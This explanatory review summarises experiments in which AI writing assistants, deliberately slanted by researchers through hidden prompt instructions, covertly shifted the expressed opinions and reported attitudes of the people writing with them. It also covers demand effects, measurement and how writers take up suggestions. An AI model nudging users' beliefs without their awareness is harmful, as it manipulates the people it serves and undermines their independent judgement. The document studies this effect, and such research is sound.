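# Does writing with an AI assistant change what the writer believes?

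## What the question is and how belief change is measured

AI writing assistants suggest, draft or revise text for their users. Most run on language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Suppose someone is replying to an online discussion about whether social media is good for society. They type "In my view" and stop to think. A second or two later, the assistant suggests the rest of the sentence in grey text, "social media does more to isolate people than to connect them." The writer reads this, finds nothing wrong with it and presses Tab to accept it. The post now presents the claim as the writer's own view.

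The view expressed in a text written with an AI assistant may differ from the writer's attitude, meaning their own evaluation of the issue. Experiments since 2023 have found that people who write about an issue with a slanted assistant, meaning one configured to favour one side, tend to report attitudes closer to that side afterwards. Psychologists have proposed since the 1950s that arguing a case can change the mind of the person arguing it, and the same may be happening here. It may also be that just reading the assistant's sentences would have had the same effect.

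When a writer accepts an AI assistant's suggestion, the text changes at once, and with it the expressed opinion, which is the stance readers find in the text. The attitude the writer reports in a survey afterwards may also change, and the attitude the writer still holds some weeks later may change too. These three can change independently, and only the two attitudes bear on what the writer believes.

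An AI assistant can change the opinion a text expresses without changing what the writer believes. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults rate their agreement with political propositions and write a paragraph on each. The writers then received an AI-generated paragraph on the same proposition and were told to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of these paragraphs, mostly lightly. Readers who did not know where the paragraphs came from judged the writers to be 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, than they seemed from their own paragraphs, and 7.8 points more confident. These differences could arise without any writer changing their mind. Most writers disliked the idea of AI making their stance seem more extreme.

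Writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. The model may have put what they already believed into better words, or reading a more forceful statement of their view may have already strengthened it. It is impossible to tell which from the paragraphs alone.

Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion is also weak evidence that a writer's beliefs have changed. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) quotes one writer who later said that the suggestions contained points "that I do agree with" but that had not come to mind during the writing. That writer's post changed, and the writer may have gained new reasons, but they did not change sides.

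### Forms of assistance

How much the writer contributes depends on the kind of tool. An inline suggestion is a continuation shown at the cursor, which the writer can accept, edit or ignore. Bhat and colleagues call this the most common way that AI suggestions enter people's writing, through email programs and word processors. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), suggestions appeared automatically whenever a participant stopped typing for three quarters of a second. Each was at least two sentences long, and participants accepted it word by word. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes an editor that shows a suggestion only when the writer presses a button. The suggestion is a single sentence, which the writer can accept up to the next punctuation mark. In both designs, the writer composes the surrounding text and can take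 the argument in a different direction.

When a model writes a whole draft on request, the person contributes much less, although how much less depends on what they give it. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the model wrote some paragraphs from only a number between 0 and 100 for the writer's agreement with the proposition, so it supplied all the reasons and wording. It wrote others from bullet points in which the writer had given the reasons. When a tool rewrites existing text, the writer has already supplied the reasons and a first wording.

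Röttger and colleagues compared these inputs by how far the AI version shifted readers' impressions, averaged over twenty 100-point scales for qualities such as clarity and anger. The shift was 10.5 points when the model had only the number, 10.2 when it had bullet points, 6.0 when it was told to "improve" a full paragraph and 4.8 when it was told to "rewrite" one. Surprisingly, the AI changed readers' impressions almost as much when writers supplied their own reasons as bullet points as when they supplied none. This suggests that much of what readers pick up comes from the wording, but wording may not affect the writer to the same degree.

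*Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) proposes a single scale for all such tools, the "amplification ratio", which is the entropy of the system's output divided by the entropy of the user's input. Entropy measures how much information a text carries. A chatbot that writes an essay from a one-line prompt has a high ratio, and so does a grammar checker, because the user often only clicks "Accept". This limits the measure's use here, because a writer can accept either a corrected comma or a borrowed argument with one click, but only the argument is likely to affect what the writer believes.

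### Measuring an attitude

Researchers cannot observe an attitude directly, so they ask about it, usually with a rating scale. Röttger and colleagues used a scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") through 50 ("ambivalent") to 100 ("strongly agree"). Jakesch and colleagues asked "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" and offered a handful of answers. They also asked narrower questions about friendships, mental health, false information and regulation. A fine scale detects small changes that a coarse one misses, but it also picks up noise, since a person who answers 62 today may answer 68 tomorrow without having reconsidered.

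A rating means little without a comparison, so studies typically assign people to groups at random. Jakesch and colleagues split 1,506 participants into a control group that wrote without an assistant, a group whose assistant favoured social media and a group whose assistant criticised it. Random assignment makes the groups' prior opinions similar on average, so a clear difference afterwards suggests the assistant caused it. Because this method compares only averages, it cannot identify which individuals changed their opinions or distinguish a small shift in many people from a large shift in a few.

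The alternative is to compare people with their own earlier answers. In their final study, Röttger and colleagues asked 7,996 readers, who had written nothing themselves, how much they agreed with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph. Some paragraphs were off-topic, to show how much answers change on their own. Comparing each person with their own earlier answer removes most of the variation between people, so smaller shifts can be detected. But someone who has just committed to an answer may feel bound to repeat it. Methodologists disagree about how serious this problem is, but Jakesch and colleagues avoided it by not asking for a rating beforehand.

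Instead, they asked participants at the end to recall what they had believed before taking part. The assistants shifted these recollections as well, by 14% of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average), so recollection is an imperfect baseline. Some people may have come to think they had always leaned toward the assistant's view, though they may simply have wanted their answers to be consistent.

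Expressing differences in standard deviations also makes results from different scales comparable. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. To measure expressed opinion, Jakesch and colleagues had independent judges label the sentences in participants' posts. A sentence counted as 1 if it argued that social media is good for society, −1 if it argued the opposite, and 0 if it argued both or neither. On average, posts from each assisted group scored about 0.29 further toward the assistant's slant than the control group's posts. The standard deviation was 0.58, so d = 0.29 / 0.58 = 0.5.

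Jakesch and colleagues call that a large effect, but by the usual rule of thumb a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 places the average member of the shifted group beyond about 69% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For attitudes, the same experiment found a d of 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, or about 58%. By this measure, the effect on the text was more than twice as large as the effect on attitudes.

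When belief is measured matters as much as how far it moves. The average participant spent 5.9 minutes on the whole task, so the survey measured beliefs within minutes of writing. Arguments still fresh in the mind can influence an answer, but that influence can fade. A follow-up survey some weeks later would show whether it had.

### Answers that please the researcher

Participants often try to work out what a study is about, and some then give the answer they think the researcher wants. The resulting bias is called a demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, trace the concern to a 1962 paper by Orne, who described participants trying to be "good subjects". For example, a participant who notices that a slanted assistant's suggestions all praise social media may guess the study's purpose and give a favourable answer.

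Researchers guard against this by hiding their purpose. Mummolo and Peterson cite a 2007 experiment on racial attitudes in which Kam told participants that the subject was "people and places in the news" and mixed in unrelated questions. Researchers can also separate the main question from the treatment, so Jakesch and colleagues did not ask theirs straight after the writing task. When they later asked participants what they thought the study's purpose was, about 14% mentioned that it might concern the assistant's effect on people's opinions.

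Studies differ somewhat on how much demand effects distort results. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five published experimental designs with more than 12,000 online participants and told some of them, at random, what the researchers expected to find. On average, this did not change their answers. Even paying participants to answer as expected changed answers in only some of the experiments. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, induced demand in 11 classic tasks and estimated bounds on its influence that averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

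*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* finds a larger effect, an average shift of 0.21 towards the hypothesis on a scale interpreted much like Cohen's d. It pools 252 results from 52 studies that manipulated explicit cues about what the researchers expected. The results varied widely, and the analysis predicts that effects in further studies will range from 0.89 in the researchers' favour to 0.46 against them, so demand can also hide a real effect. The most recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the potential impact of these effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

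The demand effect of 0.21 is similar in size to the attitude shifts of 0.22 and 0.19, but it comes from studies that gave participants explicit cues, which Jakesch and colleagues did not do. If only the 14% who guessed something of the purpose reacted to it, each by 0.21, the group average would move by about 0.03. At 0.89, the top of the predicted range, it would move by about 0.12. Demand effects are therefore unlikely to explain the whole shift, though this rough estimate can't rule them out because participants may not have fully reported their suspicions.

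A related problem is that a person who has just posted that social media isolates people may say the same in a survey two minutes later merely to avoid contradicting themselves, even if they haven't changed their mind. No cover story would prevent this, because the person doesn't need to guess the hypothesis to answer this way.

### The candidate explanations

If some of the shift in belief is real, there are four main possible explanations. According to the exposure account, reading the suggestions is enough to change beliefs and writing adds little, so a slanted assistant works much as a slanted leaflet would.

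In the other three, the act of writing itself plays a role. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort that comes from inconsistency between thoughts or acts. A writer who has put their name to a claim they reject can ease that discomfort by rejecting the claim less strongly. Self-perception means inferring one's own attitude from one's behaviour and its circumstances, much as an observer would. A writer with no firm view looks at the post and concludes that they believe what it says. In self-persuasion, people are convinced by arguments they have produced themselves. This last idea does not easily fit the writer who pressed Tab, since the argument came from the assistant.

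These accounts can all be true at once, even of the same writer. Jakesch and colleagues say they cannot determine the mechanism. They consider new information, a wish to meet others' expectations, and changes in behaviour that then alter opinion, and they suspect behaviour played a part. Their design could not isolate the effect of behaviour, because everyone who saw the suggestions was also writing a post.

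In the strongest case, all four would have to explain internalisation, in which writers come to hold as their own a view that first appeared in the text they produced. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, restates a 1950s model from social psychology that distinguishes internalisation from compliance, in which people go along to gain reward or approval, and from identification, in which they adopt a view because of their tie to whoever holds it. People who internalise a view accept it because it fits their own values, and they keep it after the source of influence has gone.

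Showing that a writer has internalised a view from an AI assistant requires a fairly demanding test. The view must be new to the writer, and attitudes must shift more than they do among people who wrote unaided. The shift should still be there weeks later, in a survey with no visible connection to the writing task. It should also extend to questions the text didn't address, such as whether governments should regulate social media companies. Jakesch and colleagues compared assisted writers with unaided ones in their experiment, but they did not test whether the shift lasted.

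## Experiments in which a slanted assistant moved writers' views

Earlier work cited by Jakesch and colleagues suggests that biased predictive text affects what people write in reviews of films and restaurants. Their 2023 experiment was the first to show that slanted suggestions can also sway people on a public issue, and that they can change the writer's attitude as well as the text.

### The 2023 experiment

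Participants saw a page that looked like Reddit, a discussion site, with a post asking whether social media is good for society. They had to reply in at least five sentences. The researchers chose this question because it is politically relevant but not so controversial that entrenched views would interfere. An effect is probably easier to find on such a topic than on one like abortion, so the result may not apply to issues on which people made up their minds long ago.

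Two of the three groups wrote with an assistant that ran on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers slanted the assistant with hidden instructions. Whenever a participant paused, the software sent GPT-3 the unfinished post with an instruction in front of it, such as "Explain why social media is good for society". The participant saw only GPT-3's continuation. The researchers also tried fine-tuning (training a model further on selected examples), but the fine-tuned models did not consistently take the intended side.

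One instruction at the start was not enough when the writer disagreed. GPT-3 predicts likely text, and a post that has criticised social media for four sentences will probably criticise it in the fifth, so its suggestions tended to follow participants who argued strongly for the other side. The researchers fixed this by inserting a second instruction directly before the participant's last sentence: "One sentence continuing the essay explaining why social media is good". This kept the instruction close to where GPT-3 began writing, however long the participant had argued the opposite. Someone who had just written that social media makes teenagers anxious might then see a suggestion that it also helps them find friends.

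The study's 500 judges labelled a sample of GPT-3's suggestions. Of the full sentences it suggested, 86% supported the intended side and 8% were balanced. When a participant had already begun a sentence and GPT-3 only finished it, 62% supported the intended side and 19% argued both sides. Starting a sentence themselves evidently gave participants some protection against the slant, at least for that sentence.

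The judges also labelled the 9,223 sentences in participants' posts. In the control group, 38% of sentences argued that social media is bad for society and 28% that it is good. Participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These ratios come from a logistic regression, which normally compares odds rather than percentages. If these ratios do so too, the favourable share would rise from 28% to about 44% and the critical share from 38% to about 55%, which are substantial increases but less than a doubling.

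The effect on attitudes was smaller, with a d of about 0.2. In the later survey, 45% of people who had written with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Jakesch and colleagues report results only for this overall question, not for the narrower ones they also asked, so it is unclear whether the shift spread to related matters, as it should if writers had internalised the view.

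### How the shift might have arisen

Most participants did not accept whatever text appeared, although earning $1.50 for a short task gave them an obvious reason to. If everyone had, the posts would be weak evidence of what the writers thought. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help, wrote another 25% jointly with the assistant and accepted only 11.5% whole. About one in four accepted nothing, while one in ten let the assistant write more than three quarters of the post. People whose own views probably matched the assistant's accepted more.

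The text shifted more among participants who wrote quickly. Among those who finished their post in under 160 seconds, it moved 0.38 points towards the assistant's side on the scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.29 overall. Among those who took four to six minutes, ample time for five sentences, it still moved 0.20 points. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience contributed to the effect on the text but does not explain all of it. This seems right, although the comparison between fast and slow writers is imperfect. Accepting suggestions itself saves time, so the fast group would include more people whose posts were largely the assistant's work even if nobody had been careless.

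The researchers also asked whether the assistant had convinced people gradually. Posts in the control group typically opened with two positive sentences, followed by two critical ones and a critical conclusion. Posts written with the critical assistant kept roughly this shape but were more negative from the first sentence, and posts written with the favourable assistant were more positive throughout. The researchers reason that persuasion by good arguments should build up over time, as others have observed in people who write together. Since the assistant's influence was there from the start and did not grow, they doubt that new information fully explains it.

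This argument is weaker than it looks because it concerns the text, not the writer's attitude. The assistant could offer suggestions from the first pause, and its hidden instructions kept pushing in the same direction until the last sentence, so one would expect a steady effect on the text however the writer's beliefs were changing. Someone could have become gradually more convinced over five minutes without the order of their sentences showing it. To observe gradual persuasion directly, researchers would have to interrupt people at different points and ask what they think.

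Their other main clue is that few participants noticed the assistant's slant. When the assistant supported the participant's own view, only 10% said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. When it contradicted their view, 30% said so, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced. Participants also tended to see the assistant as an expert, and only 15% of those it contradicted denied that it was knowledgeable. About a third of the people whose views it supported thought it had inspired or changed their argument, as did about a fifth of those whose views it opposed.

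Jakesch and colleagues take this as a sign that the influence was partly subconscious. But people who find an argument convincing usually find it reasonable too, so ordinary persuasion would produce many of the same answers. The grouping is also a little unreliable, because the researchers sorted participants by what they remembered believing beforehand, and the assistants had shifted those memories as well. The assistant may have persuaded some of the people who appear to have agreed with it all along.

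The researchers suspect that changes in behaviour played a part. As evidence, they point out that the assistant strongly influenced participants who accepted suggestions often. But these were disproportionately people who already agreed with it. Accepting suggestions could have changed participants' views or resulted from them, and the experiment randomly assigned only the assistant, not the number of suggestions each person accepted. Bhat and colleagues have since used logs of 1,291 co-writing sessions to trace how suggested ideas enter a text.

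### The 2026 experiments

Because the first experiment covered only one topic, its result may have been particular to social media. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reported soon after publication that the team had repeated the experiment on a second topic with a similar result. In March 2026, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published a much fuller follow-up in *Science Advances*, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with two experiments and 2,582 participants in total. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, describes both experiments as preregistered. The researchers put their plans on record before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

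In the first experiment, reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 participants each wrote a short essay on standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help. A second had an assistant, running on GPT-3.5, that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third had no assistant but first read a list of AI-generated arguments for testing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed a question about testing with questions on unrelated topics.

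People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The scale ran from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. An average shift of half a point would result if half of the people moved one step, or if one in eight went all the way from "no" to "yes".

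Comparing this shift with the 2023 result requires knowing how widely the answers were spread. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation can hardly exceed 2 points, and only if half the people choose each end, so a shift of almost half a point corresponds to a d of nearly 0.25 or more. If the standard deviation was about 1.2, which would be fairly ordinary for such a scale, d would be about 0.4. The effect was therefore at least as large as the 0.22 and 0.19 that Jakesch and colleagues found, and it may have been twice as large.

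Neuroscience News reports that the attitudes of people who read the static list "did not shift as much" as those of people who saw suggestions while writing. Both groups received one-sided AI-generated arguments and wrote an essay, so the comparison helps show whether the way the arguments are presented matters. The abstract concludes that having biased information more readily in mind does not fully explain the assistant's influence. However, a list is easier to skim than a phrase that appears in the middle of one's own sentence, so the two groups may not have paid equal attention to the arguments.

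Another result seems to suggest the opposite. Roughly 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and Dolan writes that even their views shifted. Many of them presumably disagreed with the assistant, since people with opposing views accepted fewer suggestions in the 2023 experiment. That should have made a shift towards the assistant's view harder to find, which makes the result more impressive. Williams-Ceci, the lead author, concludes that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough".

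This finding calls for some caution because Williams-Ceci describes it slightly differently, saying that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". This could mean that the researchers analysed these participants separately and found a shift. It could also mean that the average of the whole group shifted with these participants included, which would be a weaker result, since the other 70% might have produced most of the movement. Even someone who never presses Tab still sees the suggestions while writing, and may put an idea from them in their own words or reorder their points to answer an objection.

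### Four more topics and a warning

The second experiment covered more divisive topics. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 1,097 participants to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4, and its suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on voting rights and fracking. In an example from Science News, a participant answering whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

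This time the researchers measured attitudes weeks before the writing task as well as after it. After such a gap, few people would remember their earlier answers well enough to feel bound by them. According to Dolan, the people with an assistant moved towards its position, and the control group did not move. Naaman, the senior author, says that the shift appeared "across different topics, and across different political leanings". Many people have firm views on the death penalty, so this partly answers the worry that the 2023 result depended on an easy topic. The suggestions were slanted to the left on two topics and to the right on the other two, so participants were probably not just drifting in one political direction.

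In this experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias, either before they started writing or immediately afterwards. They expected this to help, because similar warnings have protected people against misinformation in other studies, but attitudes shifted about as much with a warning as without one.

This result may not rule out a small benefit. If the 1,097 participants were split evenly into four groups (no assistant, assistant alone, warning before, explanation after), each group had about 270 people. With groups that size, the researchers would probably detect a warning that eliminated the shift, but they could easily miss one that reduced it by a fifth. Naaman told Neuroscience News that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci is a little more careful in one of the remarks Dolan quotes, saying that information about the bias "didn't reliably reduce" the influence.

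The warning's failure fits what participants said about the assistant. About three quarters of those with AI support called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", as in 2023, and most disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments. A writer given a general warning that some suggestions will be one-sided must still recognise which ones are. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning must appear alongside the suggestion to have any effect.

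Warnings also failed in a different setting. Röttger and colleagues showed some of 669 writers a pop-up before they edited an AI-generated paragraph and again before they chose between it and their own. In one version, they read that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers who saw such messages were no more likely to edit the paragraph or to prefer their own. The researchers measured which text people accepted, not what they believed, so the study does not confirm the result on attitudes. It does suggest that people who know about a bias in general often do nothing about it in a particular text.

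The warnings also have some bearing on demand effects, in which participants give the answer they think the researchers expect. Participants who have just been told that the assistant was biased can guess fairly well what the researchers are studying. If the shift came mainly from demand effects, one might expect informed and uninformed participants to answer differently, but their answers did not differ noticeably. This evidence is only indirect, because informed participants might show influence to please the researchers or hide it to look independent, and the two could cancel out.

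### What the experiments say about the cause

Williams-Ceci, the lead author, told Dolan that the experiments "were not designed to pinpoint a specific cognitive mechanism", but names cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning as candidates. Biased scanning means searching memory for reasons on only one side, so that those reasons dominate the later judgement. For instance, a participant who spends five minutes thinking of benefits of standardised testing may have mostly benefits in mind when giving an opinion in the survey.

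Williams-Ceci is more confident that the effect had something to do with people writing in a more biased way, but infers this from older psychological research showing that behaviour can change attitudes. In the 2026 experiments, people with the slanted assistant wrote differently and then reported different attitudes, but a suggestion could have affected the essay and the attitude separately. The weaker effect of the static list is the best evidence in the data that reading arguments does not fully explain the effect. Accepting suggestions does not seem to be necessary, since attitudes also shifted among people who accepted none.

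Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman co-wrote both papers that report these three experiments, and participants in each experiment wrote in a custom editor with suggestions at the cursor. The repeated results show that the effect does not depend on one topic or one version of GPT, but not whether other researchers would find it with different software and recruitment methods.

### Whole drafts and unslanted assistants

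Many people ask a chatbot for a complete draft instead of accepting suggestions phrase by phrase, and most assistants have no deliberate slant. The best studies of this kind of use have examined the text more than the writer. Röttger and colleagues asked writers to rate each proposition before they saw any AI-generated paragraph, but do not report asking again. Their finding that the AI versions sounded more extreme therefore applies only to the opinions expressed in the text. A second rating could have shown whether people who approve a more extreme version of their view come to hold it.

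*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found a shift toward taking no side. In the experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A chatbot running on GPT-4o mini was available to 55 of them to use however they liked, and the other 45 wrote without one. About half of the people with the chatbot used it little or only for information and advice, and their essays resembled those of the control group. Among those who used it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the control group. The heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the control group did, but were about as satisfied with them.

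The two results may be compatible. Röttger and colleagues' models always received the writer's position, at least as a number, so they had a stance to amplify. A chatbot that receives only the question about money and happiness has no stance to amplify and may well produce an even-handed essay. If so, the same kind of assistant can make a text more extreme or more neutral, depending on what the writer gives it.

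Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavily assisted essays fail to convey what their users really think. Their data cannot quite establish this, because the questionnaires before and after the task asked about writing and AI but did not have participants rate their views on money and happiness. An essay that takes no side might misrepresent someone with a firm opinion or accurately represent someone without one. Participants also decided how much to use the chatbot, and those without a clear view may have relied on it more because they needed something to say. The essays' neutrality could therefore partly reflect the writers' lack of a view rather than the chatbot's influence.

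*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) measures attitudes after people either argued about politics in a dialogue with an AI or wrote an essay without one. When the dialogue was in line with the participant's own attitude, opinions became less polarised than after essay writing (d = 0.43). Participants' stance on the topic moved towards the other side, but their views on three issues the dialogue had not covered did not change. Dialogues that ran against the participant's attitude had smaller immediate effects, and the researchers caution that their overall comparison between the AI and non-AI groups had limited statistical power.

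These figures can't be transferred to writing assistants, because an AI in a dialogue can answer objections, whereas an inline suggestion only offers the next few words. The result does show that the form of an exchange can matter a great deal. It also gives a reason to be careful about calling any shift internalisation, since the change here was limited to the topic people had just discussed.

### How far the results reach and how long the shift lasts

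The researchers made their assistants much more one-sided than most products are. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out what such an assistant could do. An ordinary assistant might favour one side only slightly, or favour different sides on different days, so its effect on attitudes could be much smaller. But a company or government that wanted to influence people could produce a strong slant as easily as the researchers did, with a few lines of hidden text.

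The 2023 participants were US adults who take part in online studies for pay, and six in ten leaned liberal. They wrote to a stranger on an imitation website, with nothing at stake. People writing under their own name to colleagues or voters might resist a slanted suggestion more, because they will have to defend what they say, but saying something in public might also make them more attached to it. The models in these experiments, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are several generations old, and newer ones may offer better arguments or fit their suggestions more closely to what the writer has already said.

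All three experiments measured the shift in a survey after the writing task. The second 2026 experiment also measured attitudes weeks before the writing, which shows that people had moved from an older position but not that they stayed at the new one. Dolan notes that it remains unclear whether the shift persists over weeks or months. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they had caused was "likely transient" and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in advertising. They later contacted their participants again to explain the experiment, and 1,469 people completed this debriefing, but the paper reports no second measurement of attitudes.

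A short-lived effect could still matter if people use the same assistant every day. Jakesch and colleagues argue that their experiment may understate the real influence because each participant used the assistant only once. Naaman told Science News that to change the outcome of an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". Both arguments assume that small shifts add up, or at least that repeated use renews them before they fade.

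A recent experiment with chatbots gives some reason to doubt this. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation with an AI moved people's attitudes on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, by 0.36 standard deviations against their initial view. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect, although the researchers made every effort to expose participants to the persuasive material. A writing assistant may be more persuasive than a chatbot that has to bring up a political subject unprompted, because its user has already chosen to write about the issue. But the large effect came from the setting most like the writing experiments, a single session in which the researchers chose the topic and paid people to attend to it.

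## How writers take up suggestions

The experiments compared people's attitudes after they had written with or without a slanted assistant. They provide less information about how writers decide what to do with each suggestion. To study these decisions, Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the US and UK who had just written about social media with an assistant that either praised or criticised it. They also reanalysed the logs of the 2023 experiment.

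For the interviews, the researchers built a tool that replayed each writing session from the recorded keystrokes. Participants watched their post being written again, with each suggestion appearing where it originally had, and the interviewer paused the replay to ask what they had been thinking. This helped participants remember, but they may still have come up with reasons afterwards for things they did without much thought. Some questions were also leading. For example, the interview guide included a question about whether participants had considered a suggestion and compared it with their own ideas, which could lead them to describe a quick press of Tab as a deliberate choice.

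### Reading, judging and adapting

In the classic psychological account of writing, the writer reads the question, searches memory for relevant experiences and facts, and then puts them into words. The participants started this way. One thought of friends made during the pandemic, and another of how their wife had lost some friendships over political arguments on social media.

In a study by Bhat and colleagues, when participants paused to think, a suggestion appeared within a second or two, often before they had finished forming a sentence. Because it appeared at the cursor, they found it hard to ignore. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," said one participant, a trained writer. "I'm reading the sentence." This participant began typing quickly to keep suggestions from appearing. Bhat and colleagues call this first step "attention capture", and they advise designers to save inline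 suggestions for moments when the writer's direction is already clear.

Next, the writer judges the suggestion by asking "Do I agree?" rather than "What do I think?" The first question takes less work to answer. If the suggestion says that social media can be addictive, the writer only has to check that sentence against what they already believe. Without a suggestion, they would have to find an idea about social media, decide whether it is any good and phrase it.

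The main reason participants gave for accepting a suggestion was that they agreed with it, though often only loosely. One accepted sentences because they did not contradict anything they planned to write. Others admired the wording, and one began to believe a suggestion because it sounded like the work of someone who had researched the subject. Some kept suggestions unless something was wrong with them, although in this editor the grey suggested text disappeared unless they accepted it.

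Participants rejected suggestions that they disagreed with or that did not sound like them. One rejected a point because they had no personal experience of it and did not think it fair to comment. Another found the suggestions too average to count as their own opinion. As the session went on, two participants who had read the first few suggestions in full began pressing Tab before reaching the end of the sentence, and three others grew more and more annoyed with the assistant.

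In the third step, writers adapt the suggestions they have accepted. Many edits were small, such as changing "however" to "but". One participant deleted "overall" from a suggested claim that social media is good for society overall, because they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the harms. The same person accepted two general sentences and then added a personal experience to explain why they agreed. In the classic account, the experience would have come first and led to the claim. Another participant described their edited text as "the same ideas, but just written differently". Bhat and colleagues link this step to self-persuasion, because the writer is giving reasons for a claim that came from the assistant.

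Rejected suggestions could also affect what people wrote. Two participants disagreed with a suggestion so strongly that their next sentences argued against it, so the suggestion still determined what they wrote about. Suggestions may have affected people in this way in the 2026 experiment that Dolan describes, even if they accepted none of the assistant's words.

### What the logs add

Nineteen interviews can show that something happens but not how often, so Bhat and colleagues also analyzed logs from 1,291 writing sessions, after removing incomplete records and sessions with unusual timings. On average, people with an assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than the control group (roughly 249 seconds compared with 269). The median participant with an assistant accepted 28 words of a 112-word post and finished about 10% sooner than the median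 participant without one.

Writers spent the time largely on reading. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session, and only while the writer was not typing. People without an assistant also stop to think, so the researchers calculated that suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds during the control group's pauses. The assistant therefore seems to have added about 40 seconds of reading and judging to a task of about four minutes. This fits what the interviewees described and is evidence against the idea that most people pressed Tab just to finish the task sooner.

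To find out whether suggested ideas ended up in the posts, the researchers used a language model to sort both suggestions and posts into 20 topics, such as privacy, loneliness, and addiction and distraction. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it, compared with those who saw none. When the researchers counted only text participants had typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

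Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the probability rises by less than these figures suggest. Suppose that 20% of people write about privacy without seeing a suggestion about it. Their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.97 gives odds of about 1, or 50%. Multiplying by 1.65 gives odds of about 0.41, or 29%. The increases in text were also modest. Each further suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on it in the finished post, and about 2 more among the words participants typed themselves.

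### Who was following whom

These figures do not show that the suggestions caused people to write about those topics. An inline suggestion continues what the writer has already typed. If someone writes that their son can't put his phone down, the assistant will probably suggest something about addiction, and the logs will then contain both a suggestion and a post on that topic, even though the writer raised it. Writers also steer the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues found that its suggestions took the intended side less often when it was finishing a sentence the participant had begun.

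The odds calculation uses only whether a person saw any suggestion on a topic and whether they wrote anything about it, regardless of which came first. People who write long posts cover more topics, and they also pause more often, so they see more suggestions. This would produce some correlation even if nobody paid any attention to the assistant.

The odds ratio of 3.97 is partly true by definition, because anyone who accepts a suggestion about addiction has a post that mentions addiction. The odds ratio of 1.65 avoids this by leaving out accepted text, but the text people typed themselves may have come before the suggestion and prompted it, which can't happen with accepted text. Since the logs record when each key was pressed, researchers could count only what people typed after the first suggestion on a topic. Even then, some writers might have been about to raise the topic anyway.

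Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids the problem, because participants did not choose their assistant. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections and about friends and family than the control group did. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. In that group, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text. The groups had similar interests on average at the start, so the assistant is the obvious explanation for the differences in what they wrote about.

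The comparison with the control group has two small problems. When the researchers cleaned the data, they removed about 17% of the sessions in each assisted group but only 9% in the control group, so the remaining groups are not quite random. They also divided the control group's posts into sentences but the assisted posts into the stretches of text between pauses, which could affect how many topics the language model found. Neither problem much affects the comparison between the two assisted groups, which differed clearly from each other.

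The group comparison does not separate suggested sentences that people accepted from those they typed themselves, so it is strong evidence that an assistant changes which ideas appear in a post, but weaker evidence that it changes which ideas people develop. The evidence for this second effect comes mainly from the interviews, in which one participant said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

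### An assistant as agenda-setter

Participants generally felt in control of their posts because they could reject or change anything. One said the assistant hadn't influenced them, since they had turned down some of its suggestions. But writers don't choose which ideas the assistant offers, and they may never find out what they would have thought of without it.

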